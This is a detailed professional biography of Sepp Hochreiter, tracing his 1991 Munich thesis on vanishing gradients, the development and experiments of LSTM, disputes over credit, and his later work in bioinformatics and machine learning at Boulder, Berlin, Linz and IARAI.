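# Sepp Hochreiter: a professional biography, from the 1991 thesis on vanishing gradients to Linz and NXAI

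## The 1991 diploma thesis in Munich

Sepp Hochreiter, born in 1967, is a German computer scientist who heads the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria. His best-known work is long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network with a built-in memory, which he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. According to Maier's *Recording available* (2026), he is the founder of NXAI, an Austrian AI company. Industriemagazin's *NEURA Robotics und NXAI* describes him as its chief scientist.

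The LSTM grew out of a student thesis on why neural networks lose earlier information. A neural network consists of simple, connected units. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result, called its activation. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal travelling along it. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs close to the desired ones. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence step by step and feeds its own earlier state back in as input, so an early item can, in principle, affect a much later output.

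Training a network requires knowing how much each weight contributed to the error. The gradient measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the gradient, sends the error backwards through the network from the outputs towards the inputs. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. In a recurrent network, the error also travels back in time. One can picture a copy of the network for each time step, with the copies stacked as layers. An error at step 100 that stems from an input at step 1 has to travel back through about a hundred layers before it reaches the weights responsible.

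Hochreiter took up this problem in his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich. The *Diplom* was then the standard first degree in German science and engineering, roughly equivalent to a master's today, and it ended with a research project, the *Diplomarbeit*. A professor set the topic and often left the daily supervision to a younger colleague. The title page, dated 15 June 1991, names Wilfried Brauer as the professor and Schmidhuber as the supervisor. Schmidhuber had recently finished a doctorate at the same university with *Dynamische neuronale Netze und das fundamentale raumzeitliche Lernproblem* (Schmidhuber, 1990), which also dealt with networks that process sequences. Neural networks were unfashionable at the time. In *Deep Learning*, a retrospective that celebrates the Munich group's work of those years, Schmidhuber (2019) recalls that "few people were interested".

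Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations into dynamic neural networks"), aimed to explain why training takes so long when the relevant input lies far in the past, and to test some remedies. He did not claim to give a full mathematical analysis and noted that he had not proved every statement rigorously. The experiments ran on Sun Sparc workstations, where other people's jobs took priority, and some took up to a week. Because computing time was limited, he made fewer comparisons between algorithms than he had wanted, and several of the results below are based on only a few runs.

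### How the error shrinks or grows

Hochreiter had already encountered the problem in a student project in 1990. When he held some of a network's weights fixed, the others often grew until the computer's floating-point numbers overflowed, and a very small learning rate only delayed this. Chapter 2 of the thesis therefore opens with four toy networks, small enough to work out by hand. In the simplest, two linear units feed each other. Each trip around the loop multiplies the signal by the product of the two weights, so the signal keeps growing if the absolute value of that product is greater than 1.

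The general case works the same way. Take an error at an output unit at the end of a sequence. To send it one step back, backpropagation multiplies it by the weight of the connection it crosses and by the slope of the receiving unit's function, meaning how strongly the unit's output reacts to a small change in its input. The next step back brings another slope and another weight. After u steps along a single route:

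error arriving = error at the output × (slope₁ × weight₁) × (slope₂ × weight₂) × … × (slopeᵤ × weightᵤ)

The error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps if the factors in brackets are mostly smaller than 1, and grows exponentially if they are mostly larger than 1.

Hochreiter mostly used the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of a logistic unit with activation y is y(1 − y), which never exceeds 0.25. In his trials the activations mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and the average slope over that range is 0.22. He gave no ten-step example, but with a slope of 0.22 and a weight of 1.0, ten steps leave 0.22¹⁰ of the error, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. A linear unit has a slope of 1 everywhere, so ten steps with a weight of 1.5 multiply the error by 1.5¹⁰, about 58, while a weight of exactly 1.0 leaves the error unchanged.

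Larger weights do not solve the problem for logistic units. A weight of about 4.5 would cancel a slope of 0.22, but large weights push a unit's activation close to 0 or 1, where the slope is almost zero. Hochreiter printed the errors that flowed back through one hidden unit (a unit that is neither input nor output) on a short task. With a weight of 0.093 on the unit's connection to itself, the error fell from 8.6 × 10⁻³ to 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ in three steps. At a weight of 2.0, it only roughly halved with each step. At 5.0, it again fell sharply, from 5.6 × 10⁻³ to 9.0 × 10⁻⁷.

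In a network with many units, the error can also take many routes, and the full error is the sum over all of them. When the weights are random and spread evenly around zero, about half of the routes carry a negative product, so most of the sum cancels and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of routes. Hochreiter's networks started with weights between −0.2 and 0.2, an average size of 0.1, which gives a factor of about 0.022 per step on a single route. For 16 units, the most he plotted, the extra routes would raise this to roughly 0.09 per step, so the error would still shrink steeply.

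The product of slopes and weights comes from the chain rule and holds for any network of this type. Estimates of its typical size are less certain because they rest on assumptions about weights and activations, which change during training. The practical diagnosis requires only the product. If it is tiny, the weights that should store an early input barely change, and training takes extremely long. A large product makes each correction overshoot, so training becomes unstable. Moving the product towards 1 is also slow, because it changes exponentially with the weights and therefore requires a very small learning rate. Training normally starts with weights near zero, so the product is tiny at first.

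Hochreiter wrote of *Fehlerrückfluß*, the backward flow of error, and treated its shrinkage and growth as two outcomes of one mechanism. Researchers now call these outcomes the vanishing gradient and the exploding gradient, terms he did not use.

### Shortening the sequence

Hochreiter tries in Chapter 3 of the thesis to avoid propagating errors back through many time steps by shortening the sequence. In the basic test, a network sees either *a* or *x*, followed by ten filler symbols in a fixed order, and must then indicate which of the two it saw. The fillers give no hint, so the network has to remember the first symbol for ten steps.

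The remedy uses two networks, an idea that Hochreiter credits to Schmidhuber. The first network learns to predict the next symbol and passes on only the symbols it fails to predict. Because the fillers are predictable, the second network soon receives only *a* or *x*, which removes the ten-step gap. However, the first network may predict an informative symbol correctly by chance and so fail to pass it on. Hochreiter proposed either passing on the time at which each symbol occurs or adding a "confidence" network that estimates how often the predictions are correct.

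Trained together, the two networks learned the task within 200 sequences, while a conventional recurrent network needed 5,000. Hochreiter reports this 25-fold gain in his closing remarks. The figure is fairly cautious, because the conventional network needed 5,000 sequences at a learning rate of 10 but 50,000 at 1.0, the rate the pair used. However, he accepted a slightly larger remaining error from the pair (0.15 against 0.1).

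The gap widened with harder material, though the new method also became less reliable. Hochreiter generated sequences of 40 symbols from a small grammar with nested patterns and stacked three networks to process them. When he trained the networks one after another, the third needed between 10,000 and 28,000 sequences in the eight runs he tabulated. Single recurrent networks failed in all five attempts, with up to 750,000 sequences. But when he trained all three stacked networks at once, 12 of 20 runs did not succeed within the limit of 17,500 sequences. Each network kept changing the input of the next one while that one was still learning.

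He also tested a more compact system of Schmidhuber's, in which the first network learns to imitate the second and so gradually takes over its knowledge. For comparison, he used conventional training on networks that had a single hidden unit and had to predict every symbol as well as give the answer. With four fillers, 21 of 34 runs succeeded, many only after hundreds of thousands of sequences. With six, none of 16 did, although Hochreiter let them run for up to five million sequences. With 20, none of nine succeeded. A variant with two hidden units and output units that also fed back into the network solved the 20-filler task in three of 22 runs. Schmidhuber's two-network system solved it within 5,000 sequences in most of 30 runs, but with 100 fillers it worked only about a third of the time.

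This works only if the sequence is predictable. If the fillers come in no particular order, the first network can't remove any of them, and the error has to travel back through as many steps as before.

### A unit with constant error flow

The approach in chapter 4 does not need a predictable sequence. Hochreiter looked for a unit whose slope times weight would equal exactly 1 at every step. For a unit connected to itself with weight w, this means f′(x) · w = 1 for every input x, which only a straight line with slope 1/w satisfies. The simplest choice is a linear unit with a self-connection of weight 1.0. Its activation changes only when new input arrives, and an error travels back along the self-connection without shrinking or growing. An input from 100 steps ago then counts as much as one from the last step. With a logistic unit of average slope and weight 1.0, the error would shrink to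 about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of its original size after 100 steps. Hochreiter named the linear unit the *KFR-Knoten*, after the German for constant error backflow. He used one unit instead of a group so that errors arriving by different routes could not cancel each other.

He also considered a more robust kind of memory, a logistic unit with two stable states that acts like a switch. Small disturbances would die away and leave the stored value intact. But a state is stable in this sense only if slope times weight is below 1 there, which makes the error die away too. Hochreiter concluded that stable states and constant error flow are contradictory aims. They are compatible only in a limiting case, at a weight of 4 and an activation of 0.5, where the "on" and "off" states have merged and the switch stores nothing.

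The linear memory unit adds up every input it receives, so after 100 steps the one that matters may be hard to distinguish in the sum. Resetting the unit to zero at the start of each sequence reduces this problem. Hochreiter also added a *Gewichtungseinheit*, a weighting unit whose activation multiplies the input to the memory unit at every step. When that activation is near zero, new input has almost no effect on the memory. The weighting unit does not multiply the self-connection, because any factor there would disrupt the constant error flow. Units of this kind were later called gates. The weighting unit can receive its input from the network's input and hidden units, or from extra units that represent how much time has passed, and it learns by backpropagation like the rest of the network.

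For the tests, Hochreiter returned to the *a*-or-*x* task, now with 100 filler symbols. The network had 103 input units, 103 output units, one linear memory unit and no hidden units. He ran three sets of trials, and in the last the fillers no longer followed a fixed order.

| Fillers | Time units | Runs | Failures | Training sequences | Final error in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | No | 5 | 0 | 4,000–5,600 | 0.1–0.3 |
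| Fixed order | Yes | 30 | 2 | 4,200–4,800 | 0.05–0.39 |
| No fixed order | Yes | 30 | 1 | 4,200–4,600 | 0.06–0.32 |

The last row matters most, because those sequences contained nothing to compress and the network still learned in 29 of 30 runs. This is good evidence that the unit could carry one piece of information across 100 steps, but the task was very simple. There was only one symbol to remember, and the network was given the start of each sequence. The standard was also lenient, since the correct answers were 1 and 0 and a run counted as a failure only if the error was still above 0.40 after 4,800 sequences. The absence of failures in the first set is weak evidence, because four of its five runs went on beyond 4,800 sequences. Hochreiter reports no results for a conventional network on the 100-filler task, so his statement that the older algorithms could not solve such problems is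 based on their failures with much shorter sequences.

Hochreiter's account of the experiments never mentions the weighting unit, so which runs used it has to be inferred. Only the second and third sets had the time units, which he had introduced a few pages earlier as one way to drive the weighting unit. The 103 input units are *a*, *x*, the 100 fillers and one unit with a constant value, so the time units were not among them and presumably fed the weighting unit. The next section of the thesis also describes the memory unit "so far" as a linear unit together with a weighting unit. The 60 runs with time units therefore probably used the weighting unit, but the text does not settle whether the first five runs did. Hochreiter did not run the same task with and without the weighting unit under otherwise equal conditions, so his results cannot show how much it contributed.

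Hochreiter trained the network in stages. For the first 400 sequences he left the connections into the memory unit unchanged while the rest of the network learned. He then trained only the memory unit's connections, at a hundredth of the learning rate, and after 4,000 sequences returned to the original arrangement. Without such a schedule, the network tends to use its memory for easier tasks, such as holding the output units for absent symbols at zero, and is then slow to free the unit again. Chapter 5 deals with this problem. Hochreiter writes there that the network *ver(sch)wendet* its recurrent units, a pun that means "uses" without the bracketed letters and "wastes" with them. He proposed that a network should detect when it had stopped improving and free up fresh units for itself, but he did not test this.

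### The untested memory module

The linear unit's stored value might matter for only one output, perhaps at the very end of a sequence, but it reached the output units at every earlier step and disturbed them. The network had to tune the outgoing weights very precisely to limit this interference. In section 4.4, "Neuronaler Langzeitspeicher" (neural long-term memory), Hochreiter proposed a second weighting unit on the output side, which multiplies the stored value before the rest of the network receives it.

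He called the combination a *Speichermodul*, or memory module, and wrote it as (g, a, (i₁, …, iₖ)). The i's are linear units with constant error flow, and having several lets the module hold more complex information. The unit g weights their input to store information at the right time, and a weights their output to retrieve it when the network needs it. Hochreiter specified that an activation of 0 blocks the signal, 0.5 lets it through unchanged and 1 amplifies it by a factor k. A logistic unit with weights near zero has an activation of about 0.5, so a new module would at first pass signals through more or less unchanged.

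The main parts of the later LSTM memory cell are recognisable in section 4.4: a linear core with constant error flow, and gates on its input and output. The section describes the design in just over a page and reports no experiment. In his closing remarks, Hochreiter wrote that constant error flow could be developed into a neural long-term memory "which still has to be tested". That remark bears directly on the later dispute over when the LSTM was invented.

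## The LSTM experiments, the doctorate and the question of credit

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber issued the first report on long short-term memory in Munich in 1995, four years after the thesis, as technical report FKI-207-95. Schmidhuber recalls celebrating the 25th anniversary of "LSTM's first failure to pass peer review" in 2020, which dates the rejection to 1995. In the article that was eventually published, they thanked several anonymous referees for comments that had improved the 1995 version. Hochreiter was still in Munich, while Schmidhuber had moved to IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano.

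*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996), the third version of the report, already contained the cell and the equations that *Neural Computation* printed in 1997. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber worded their claims more carefully in the journal. In the 1996 abstract, they wrote that the network solved complex tasks that had defeated all earlier recurrent networks. In 1997, they inserted the word "artificial" before "tasks" and added that the method cuts off part of the gradient.

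### The memory cell

At the centre of the cell is the linear unit from the thesis, with its constant self-connection of 1.0. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, renamed it the "constant error carrousel" and put a gate on either side of it. Two equations describe the cell at time step t:

s(t) = s(t − 1) + input gate(t) × g(net input(t))

output(t) = output gate(t) × h(s(t))

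Here s is the stored value, which starts at 0, and the net input is the weighted sum of the signals that reach the cell. The function g squeezes the net input into the range from −2 to 2, and h squeezes the stored value to between −1 and 1. Each gate is a logistic unit, so its activation lies between 0 and 1. It has its own weights and can receive signals from the network's inputs, the memory cells and other gates.

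Without gates, the weights around the linear unit receive contradictory corrections. If the cell should store the first symbol of a sequence and ignore the next hundred, the same incoming weight has to let the first symbol in and keep the later ones out, so some corrections push it up and others push it down. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called this the input weight conflict. The input gate removes it by closing after the first symbol, so the weight can stay large. The output gate removes the matching output weight conflict, in which the same outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value and also keep it from disturbing other units. Hochreiter had already met this conflict in his thesis.

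For example, if the input gate is fully open at step 1 and g gives 1.5, the cell stores 1.5. If the input gate then stays at 0.001, each later step can change the stored value by at most 0.002, or about 0.2 over 99 steps. The rest of the network receives nothing while the output gate is at 0. When the output gate opens to 1, the network receives h(1.5), about 0.64, or slightly more or less if the stored value has changed.

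The constant error flow also depends on a shortcut in training. When an error leaves the cell on the input side, the algorithm uses it to adjust the weights there but does not send it further back through the gates or other units. This keeps the computation for each time step proportional to the number of weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried the full gradient in a few experiments and saw no significant difference.

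The network still tended to use the cells for easier tasks, the waste that Hochreiter had described in the thesis. One remedy was to add a memory cell only once the error had stopped falling. The other was to start the output gates nearly closed, some more tightly than others, so that the network began using the cells one after another.

### The experiments

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran six groups of experiments, all on artificial data. They began with the embedded Reber grammar, then a popular test for recurrent networks, in which a small diagram of permitted transitions generates strings of letters. The second letter of each string is T or P, and the second-to-last letter repeats it after a stretch of varying length. The network reads the string letter by letter and predicts what may come next, so it has to remember the second letter almost to the end. The gap can be as short as nine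 steps, which older methods sometimes managed. A trial counted as a success only if the network predicted every letter correctly in its 256 training strings and in 256 new ones.

The figures for the rival methods come from other researchers' publications. Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL) computes the gradient while the sequence is still running. An Elman network feeds a copy of its hidden units back in as input, and recurrent cascade-correlation adds hidden units one at a time.

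| Method | Weights | Successful trials | Training strings until success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTRL, 3 hidden units | about 170 | "some fraction" | 173,000 |
| RTRL, 12 hidden units | about 494 | "some fraction" | 25,000 |
| Elman network | about 435 | 0% | more than 200,000 |
| Recurrent cascade-correlation | about 119–198 | 50% | 182,000 |
| LSTM, slowest setting | 264 | 100% | 39,740 |
| LSTM, fastest setting | 276 | 100% | 8,440 |

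LSTM's clearest gain was in reliability, as it succeeded in 148 of 150 trials over five settings. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also concluded that it learned much faster than its rivals even when the rivals' failed trials are ignored, but that holds only for the better settings. The slowest LSTM needed more strings than the larger RTRL network. The comparison with RTRL is rough because the researchers who tested RTRL had listed only their successful trials and had made the task easier by including more short strings. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber add that they did not achieve fast learning without output gates, but they give no numbers for those runs.

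This time, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tested conventional networks on a near copy of the 100-filler task from the thesis. RTRL succeeded in at most 78% of trials with a delay of four steps and in none with a delay of ten. With 100 steps, neither RTRL nor ordinary backpropagation through time succeeded within five million sequences, but Schmidhuber's two-network system succeeded in a third of the trials. LSTM succeeded in all 18 trials, after an average of 5,040 sequences. When the fillers came in random order, LSTM needed 5,680 sequences, and all the other methods failed.

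The claim of bridging more than 1,000 steps rests mainly on a harder version of this task. The network receives *x* or *y* near the start, then at least 1,000 random distractor symbols, then a trigger, and must finally output which of the two it received. The shortest gap is 1,001 steps, and training includes no shorter sequences. With 1,000 different distractors, LSTM learned the task after an average of 49,000 sequences over 20 trials. It had needed 30,000 for a gap of 51 steps with 50 distractors, so a gap about twenty times as long needed only about 60% more training. Repeating the same distractors more often slowed learning more, and with only 50 of them spread over 1,000 steps, the figure rose to 203,000. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not run RTRL or backpropagation through time here, since both had already failed at ten steps. Schmidhuber's earlier networks had also bridged more than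 1,000 steps, but only in predictable sequences. LSTM's advance was handling noise, although it still had to store just one of two symbols.

The adding problem is more demanding. Each step of the sequence supplies a random number between −1 and 1 and a marker. Two of the numbers are marked, one in the first ten steps and the other somewhere in the first half of the sequence. At the end, the network must output their sum, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It must therefore store real numbers accurately, and it gets feedback only at the end. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.04 of the target, which corresponds to an error of 0.16 in the original sum.

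A network with four memory cells and 93 weights learned this task for sequences of at least 100 steps after an average of 74,000 training sequences over ten trials. It needed 209,000 for 500 steps and 853,000 for 1,000 steps. After training, it got no more than about one in 2,560 test sequences wrong. The shortest gap between the second number and the answer is half the sequence length, so the longest version shows that the network could store information for at least 500 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber ran no rival method on this task, and their statement that no other recurrent network had solved a similar one relies on the failures at much shorter gaps. Because they saw that a cell that adds up its inputs might be unusually well suited to addition, they repeated the 100-step version with multiplication. LSTM learned that too, though it needed 1,273,000 sequences to reach good precision.

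### Limits, and the missing forget gate

LSTM still could not solve some tasks. If the answer depends on whether exactly one of two distant signals was present, learning to store only one of them does not reduce the expected error, so the network cannot learn the task in steps. On 500-step parity, where the network must determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, LSTM did worse than drawing all the weights at random until a network worked. The same random guessing beat it on a simple classification task from the earlier literature. LSTM could not reliably distinguish a signal 99 steps ago from one 100 steps ago. Replacing each ordinary hidden unit with a gated cell could also increase the number of weights up to ninefold. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left real-world data, including speech and music, to future work.

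Diagrams of an LSTM cell now usually show three gates, and many accounts attribute all three to the 1997 paper. That paper has only two. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate in *Learning to Forget* (2000), which multiplies the old stored value:

s(t) = forget gate(t) × s(t − 1) + input gate(t) × g(net input(t))

In most of the 1997 experiments the network handled separate sequences, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reset its activations after each one. A continuous stream has no such breaks, so the stored value can keep growing. The forget gate lets the cell learn when to clear itself, but it also brings back the factor on the self-connection that Hochreiter had ruled out in 1991. With the forget gate at 0.99, about 37% of an error remains after 100 steps; at exactly 1, the cell is the same as the original. Schmidhuber says the version with a forget gate is the one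 "everybody is using today". He dates the first LSTM trained with full backpropagation through time to 2005, so the 1997 shortcut is not part of the usual modern method either.

LSTM came into large-scale use much later. By Schmidhuber's account, it greatly improved Google's speech recognition on Android phones in 2015, and by 2017 Facebook used it for more than 30 billion translations a week. That year, Google researchers introduced the Transformer, which compares every item in a text with the others instead of keeping a running state. An LSTM must finish one step before starting the next, whereas a Transformer can process all positions of a training text at once. Maier, in *Five Months in Munich* (2026), counts this fit with modern hardware among the features that made the Transformer a general-purpose tool. Transformers then displaced LSTMs in large language models.

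### "Flat Minima" and the doctorate

Hochreiter did not co-write the forget-gate paper. His other main subject in Munich was generalisation, meaning how well a trained network performs on data outside its training set. He and Schmidhuber published "Flat Minima" in *Neural Computation* in 1997, the same year as the LSTM paper.

Training can end at many different settings of a network's weights that give a low error on the training data. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber looked for a flat minimum, a large region of settings in which the error hardly changes. If a weight works equally well anywhere between 2 and 3, a rough value is enough to specify it, whereas in a sharp minimum it might have to be 2.4137. A network in a flat region therefore takes less information to describe, and they argued that such a simple network is less able to memorise accidents of the training data. Their algorithm penalises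 weights if small changes to them would strongly affect the output, and this also switches off unnecessary connections and units. In a test on stock market prediction, they reported better results than with ordinary backpropagation or established ways of simplifying a network.

Hochreiter received his doctorate from the Technical University of Munich in 1999. His supervisor was Brauer, who had also set the topic of his diploma thesis. The dissertation, *Generalisierung bei neuronalen Netzen geringer Komplexität* ("Generalisation in neural networks of low complexity"), is therefore on the same subject as "Flat Minima", not on the LSTM.

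### Does the LSTM date from 1991?

JKU's *Prof. Hochreiter Receives Prestigious AI Award* dates the idea of LSTM to his 1991 diploma thesis and the first paper to 1997. A biography on the website of IEEE CAS, an engineering society, credits Hochreiter with "inventing" the LSTM in the thesis.

JKU's wording is well supported, because Hochreiter had already tested the linear unit, probably with an input gate, and sketched the module with two gates. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber understate this in their 1997 paper. They cite the thesis for the analysis of vanishing errors and for the "naive" linear unit, then introduce the two gates as their extension of that unit. Yet for the 100-step tasks of 1997 they used a single cell with an input gate and no output gate, which is very close to what Hochreiter had built six years earlier.

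If an invention has to work, the IEEE CAS wording is stronger than the thesis can support, because Hochreiter had not yet tested the complete module. The name, the squashing functions g and h, and the first results with an output gate came from his later work with Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber makes a similar distinction, dating the "basic insights" to 1991 and an architecture called LSTM to 1995.

### The analysis by Bengio and others

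Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult* in 1994. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described its analysis as more recent than the one in Hochreiter's 1991 thesis and "very similar" to it. Schmidhuber now calls the results "essentially identical". He complains that Bengio kept citing only the 1994 paper even after the two groups had written a chapter together.

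Hochreiter came first by three years. But his thesis was an unpublished student work in German, and his English-language article, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, did not appear until 1998. Bengio and his co-authors brought the problem to international readers. They also argued in general terms that if a network stores information robustly against noise, its errors must shrink. Hochreiter had found this tension too, but had worked it out only for a single logistic unit with two stable states.

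The two groups also tried different solutions. Bengio and his colleagues mostly tried other training methods, such as simulated annealing, a search that accepts some random steps that worsen the result, whereas Hochreiter changed the network's unit. Schmidhuber's complaint is about citation after the joint chapter and is no reason to doubt that the 1994 analysis was independent.

### Residual connections

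In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, a timeline on his own website, Schmidhuber (2025) traces residual connections, best known for their use in image recognition, to the thesis. He writes that the constant error flow in the thesis ran through "what's now called 'residual connections'". The name comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015). In the network it introduced, the ResNet, each block of layers adds its result to its input, so the output is x + F(x). An error can then travel back through the x term without shrinking, however many blocks there are.

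ResNets do resemble s(t) = s(t − 1) + new input, which has time steps where they have layers. Schmidhuber is not alone in seeing this. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, likens the LSTM's forget gate to a residual connection. The 1997 cell is the closer match. Kaiming He and colleagues distinguished their design from highway networks, a gated forerunner from Schmidhuber's group, on the grounds that gates can close a shortcut while their own shortcuts always stay open. The same distinction separates a ResNet from an LSTM with a forget gate, but not from Hochreiter's unit, whose self-connection is always 1.0.

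A ResNet block and the unit in Hochreiter's thesis add different things. The ResNet block computes F from x, the signal passing through it, and adds F as a correction, the "residual" of the name. In the thesis experiments, the unit added whatever arrived from the network's input, and nothing computed a correction from the stored value. Hochreiter also did not apply the idea to deep networks without loops, where He and colleagues used it. Maier describes a development in stages, from Hochreiter's analysis through the LSTM and the highway networks of May 2015 to the ResNet that December, which fits the documents better than a single date of invention. Hochreiter did use a fixed connection of weight 1.0 in 1991 to preserve the error signal, but residual learning as He and colleagues defined it is not in the thesis.

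## Colorado, Berlin and Linz: posts, institutes and honours

After his doctorate in 1999, Hochreiter did postdoctoral research at the University of Colorado Boulder and the Technical University of Berlin before moving to Linz, according to the Wilhelm Exner Medal Foundation's *Sepp Hochreiter*. His publications give rough dates for these posts. Papers he wrote with colleagues in Colorado appeared in 2001, he was publishing with Klaus Obermayer of Berlin by 2003, and he was a professor in Linz by March 2006.

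### Boulder: a network that learns to learn

In 2001 Hochreiter published a paper with Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at Boulder who was probably his host there. It describes a probabilistic model for sequences of symbols that uses LSTM's principle of storing a value and holding it. The model performed better than LSTM when the test sequences differed in length or noise from the training sequences, but it trained more slowly and got stuck in poor solutions more often.

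"Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent", from the same year, has had more influence. Hochreiter wrote it with Steven Younger and Peter Conwell, who had already worked on recurrent networks that learn while their weights stay fixed. These networks store what they learn in their changing internal state.

In their set-up, each training sequence is a small learning problem based on an unknown function. At every step, the network receives a new input and the correct answer to the previous one, and it has to predict the answer to the new input. Its first guesses can only be poor, and to improve it must infer the function from the earlier pairs. Backpropagation adjusts the weights over many such sequences, each with a different function. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the network on a function it has not seen. Any improvement during that test sequence comes from the memory cells,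 so the network has in effect acquired its own learning algorithm.

LSTM suits this task because an error late in the sequence may depend on an example near the beginning. Earlier work on learning to learn had relied largely on evolutionary search, which is practical only for small models. Hochreiter and his co-authors used gradients instead, and their network learned new quadratic functions of two variables from a few examples. These functions came from the same family as those in training, so the experiment does not show that the network could learn arbitrary problems. Large language models now do something similar when they learn a task from examples in a prompt without changing their weights.

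### Berlin: gene-expression data and proteins

In Berlin, Hochreiter and Obermayer worked on data from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. A typical study covers only a few dozen patients, so the data include far more genes than patients. Researchers want to predict something about each patient, such as tumour type, and to know which genes the prediction depends on.

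The support vector machine, a leading method of the time, separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the training examples closest to the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it runs. The standard version requires a square table of similarities between every pair of examples, and the table must satisfy a mathematical condition called positive definiteness. Hochreiter and Obermayer's "potential support vector machine", published in full in 2006, drops both requirements. It can work directly on the table of genes and patients, and it expresses the boundary in terms of genes instead of patients, so the support vectors are a short list of informative genes. In their tests, the method was at least competitive with standard ones and often better. With so few patients, though, very different gene lists can predict about equally well, so a gene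 on the list is a candidate for further study and not an established cause.

Hochreiter, Djork-Arné Clevert and Obermayer also developed FARMS (2006), a method for improving microarray measurements. The microarrays they studied measure each gene with several probes, whose readings differ. FARMS estimates the amount of RNA from each gene by treating these readings as noisy measurements of it. On standard test data, it detected real changes in gene activity with fewer false alarms than the established methods and took less computing time.

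The 1997 LSTM experiments had used only artificial data. In 2007, Hochreiter, Martin Heusel and Obermayer applied LSTM to protein homology detection, the task of recognising that a protein belongs to a family with a common evolutionary origin. Biologists usually compare two proteins by aligning their chains of amino acids, shifting them and inserting gaps until similar stretches match. This is slow when a new protein must be compared with many known ones. The researchers estimated that the most accurate methods would need about 25 days to check the 20,000 genes of a new genome against a single class, and there are hundreds of classes.

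An LSTM reads the chain once and outputs whether the protein belongs to the class. On a standard benchmark, it was about 100,000 times faster than the methods that classified slightly better, which would cut 25 days to about 20 seconds. It was also more accurate than the fastest support vector machine methods and about 100 times faster. The speed comparison covers only the classification of new proteins, and a separate network must first be trained for each class. The researchers also examined 15 protein classes with known characteristic patterns, and in eight of them the network had found the pattern by itself.

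### From bioinformatics to machine learning in Linz

Hochreiter's chair in Linz began as a post in bioinformatics. Hauer's job advertisement *Postdoc Position in Bioinformatics at Johannes Kepler University Linz, Austria* (2 March 2006) describes the Institute for Bioinformatics as "newly founded" and names Professor Hochreiter as the contact. The planned research ranged from microarrays to the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

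Hochreiter's title was still head of the Institute of Bioinformatics in August 2017, and his colleague Günter Klambauer used the same name for the institute in *Curriculum Vitae* on 18 December 2017. The Institute for Machine Learning dates from 2018, although some biographies state that he has headed it since 2006. The change looks like a renaming, because the new institute's Johannes Kepler University Linz web page gives the same building, telephone number and fax number as the old bioinformatics page, which is still online. Hochreiter has therefore run essentially one institute since 2006.

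The research had shifted before the name changed. Klambauer lists drug-discovery projects from 2009 onwards, paid for by Johnson & Johnson's pharmaceutical business and supported by the Belgian government. In 2014 the Linz team won the grand challenge of the Tox21 competition, in which entrants predicted from a chemical's structure whether it would disturb any of twelve processes in cells. The team also won six of the twelve individual contests. It used deep networks, which have many layers, to predict the toxic effects together, so that what a network learned about one effect could help it predict another.

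In "Self-Normalizing Neural Networks" (2017), Klambauer, Thomas Unterthiner, Andreas Mayr and Hochreiter addressed the problem from the 1991 thesis, vanishing gradients, in deep networks without loops. They designed a unit, the SELU, that pulls the average activation towards 0 and the variance towards 1 from layer to layer. They proved that, under certain conditions on the weights, this keeps the signal from dying out or blowing up, which also prevents vanishing and exploding gradients.

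### The LIT AI Lab, IARAI and the ELLIS Unit

By 2017 other universities, including Marburg, were trying to recruit Hochreiter. On 18 August the deputy governor of Upper Austria, the rector of JKU and Hochreiter announced at a press conference that he would stay. As Business Upper Austria's *Prof. Sepp Hochreiter entscheidet sich für Zukunft an der JKU* (2017) reports, he was to build and lead an artificial intelligence laboratory at the Linz Institute of Technology (LIT), a research institute within JKU. The province made the LIT AI Lab the core of its AI strategy, but the announcement gave no budget.

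The lab connects existing groups and is open to researchers from across the university. According to Johannes Kepler University Linz, its team includes Klambauer, Gerhard Widmer and Martina Seidl, who works on automated reasoning. Companies pay for some of the related research. In 2017 Business Upper Austria mentioned a joint deep-learning centre with the carmaker Audi to study how self-driving cars perceive traffic, and a project on fashion trends that the online retailer Zalando financed. Maier notes that Hochreiter still directed the lab in September 2026.

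The Institute of Advanced Research in Artificial Intelligence (IARAI) in Vienna was a separate venture backed by a single company, the mapping firm HERE. HERE announced it on 14 February 2019 and promised more than €25 million over five years for a team of about 30. Hochreiter and David Kreil, a data scientist from Vienna, were to lead it. The company called IARAI independent in *HERE establishes groundbreaking AI research institute with €25+ million funding* (HERE Technologies, 2019), but also expected its research to produce better maps and traffic predictions. HERE would supply its location data, which Hochreiter named as the main attraction.

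The promised funding would have run out in early 2024. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' 2026 profile, *Sepp Hochreiter*, does not list IARAI among his posts, so he has probably left. It is unclear whether the institute has closed.

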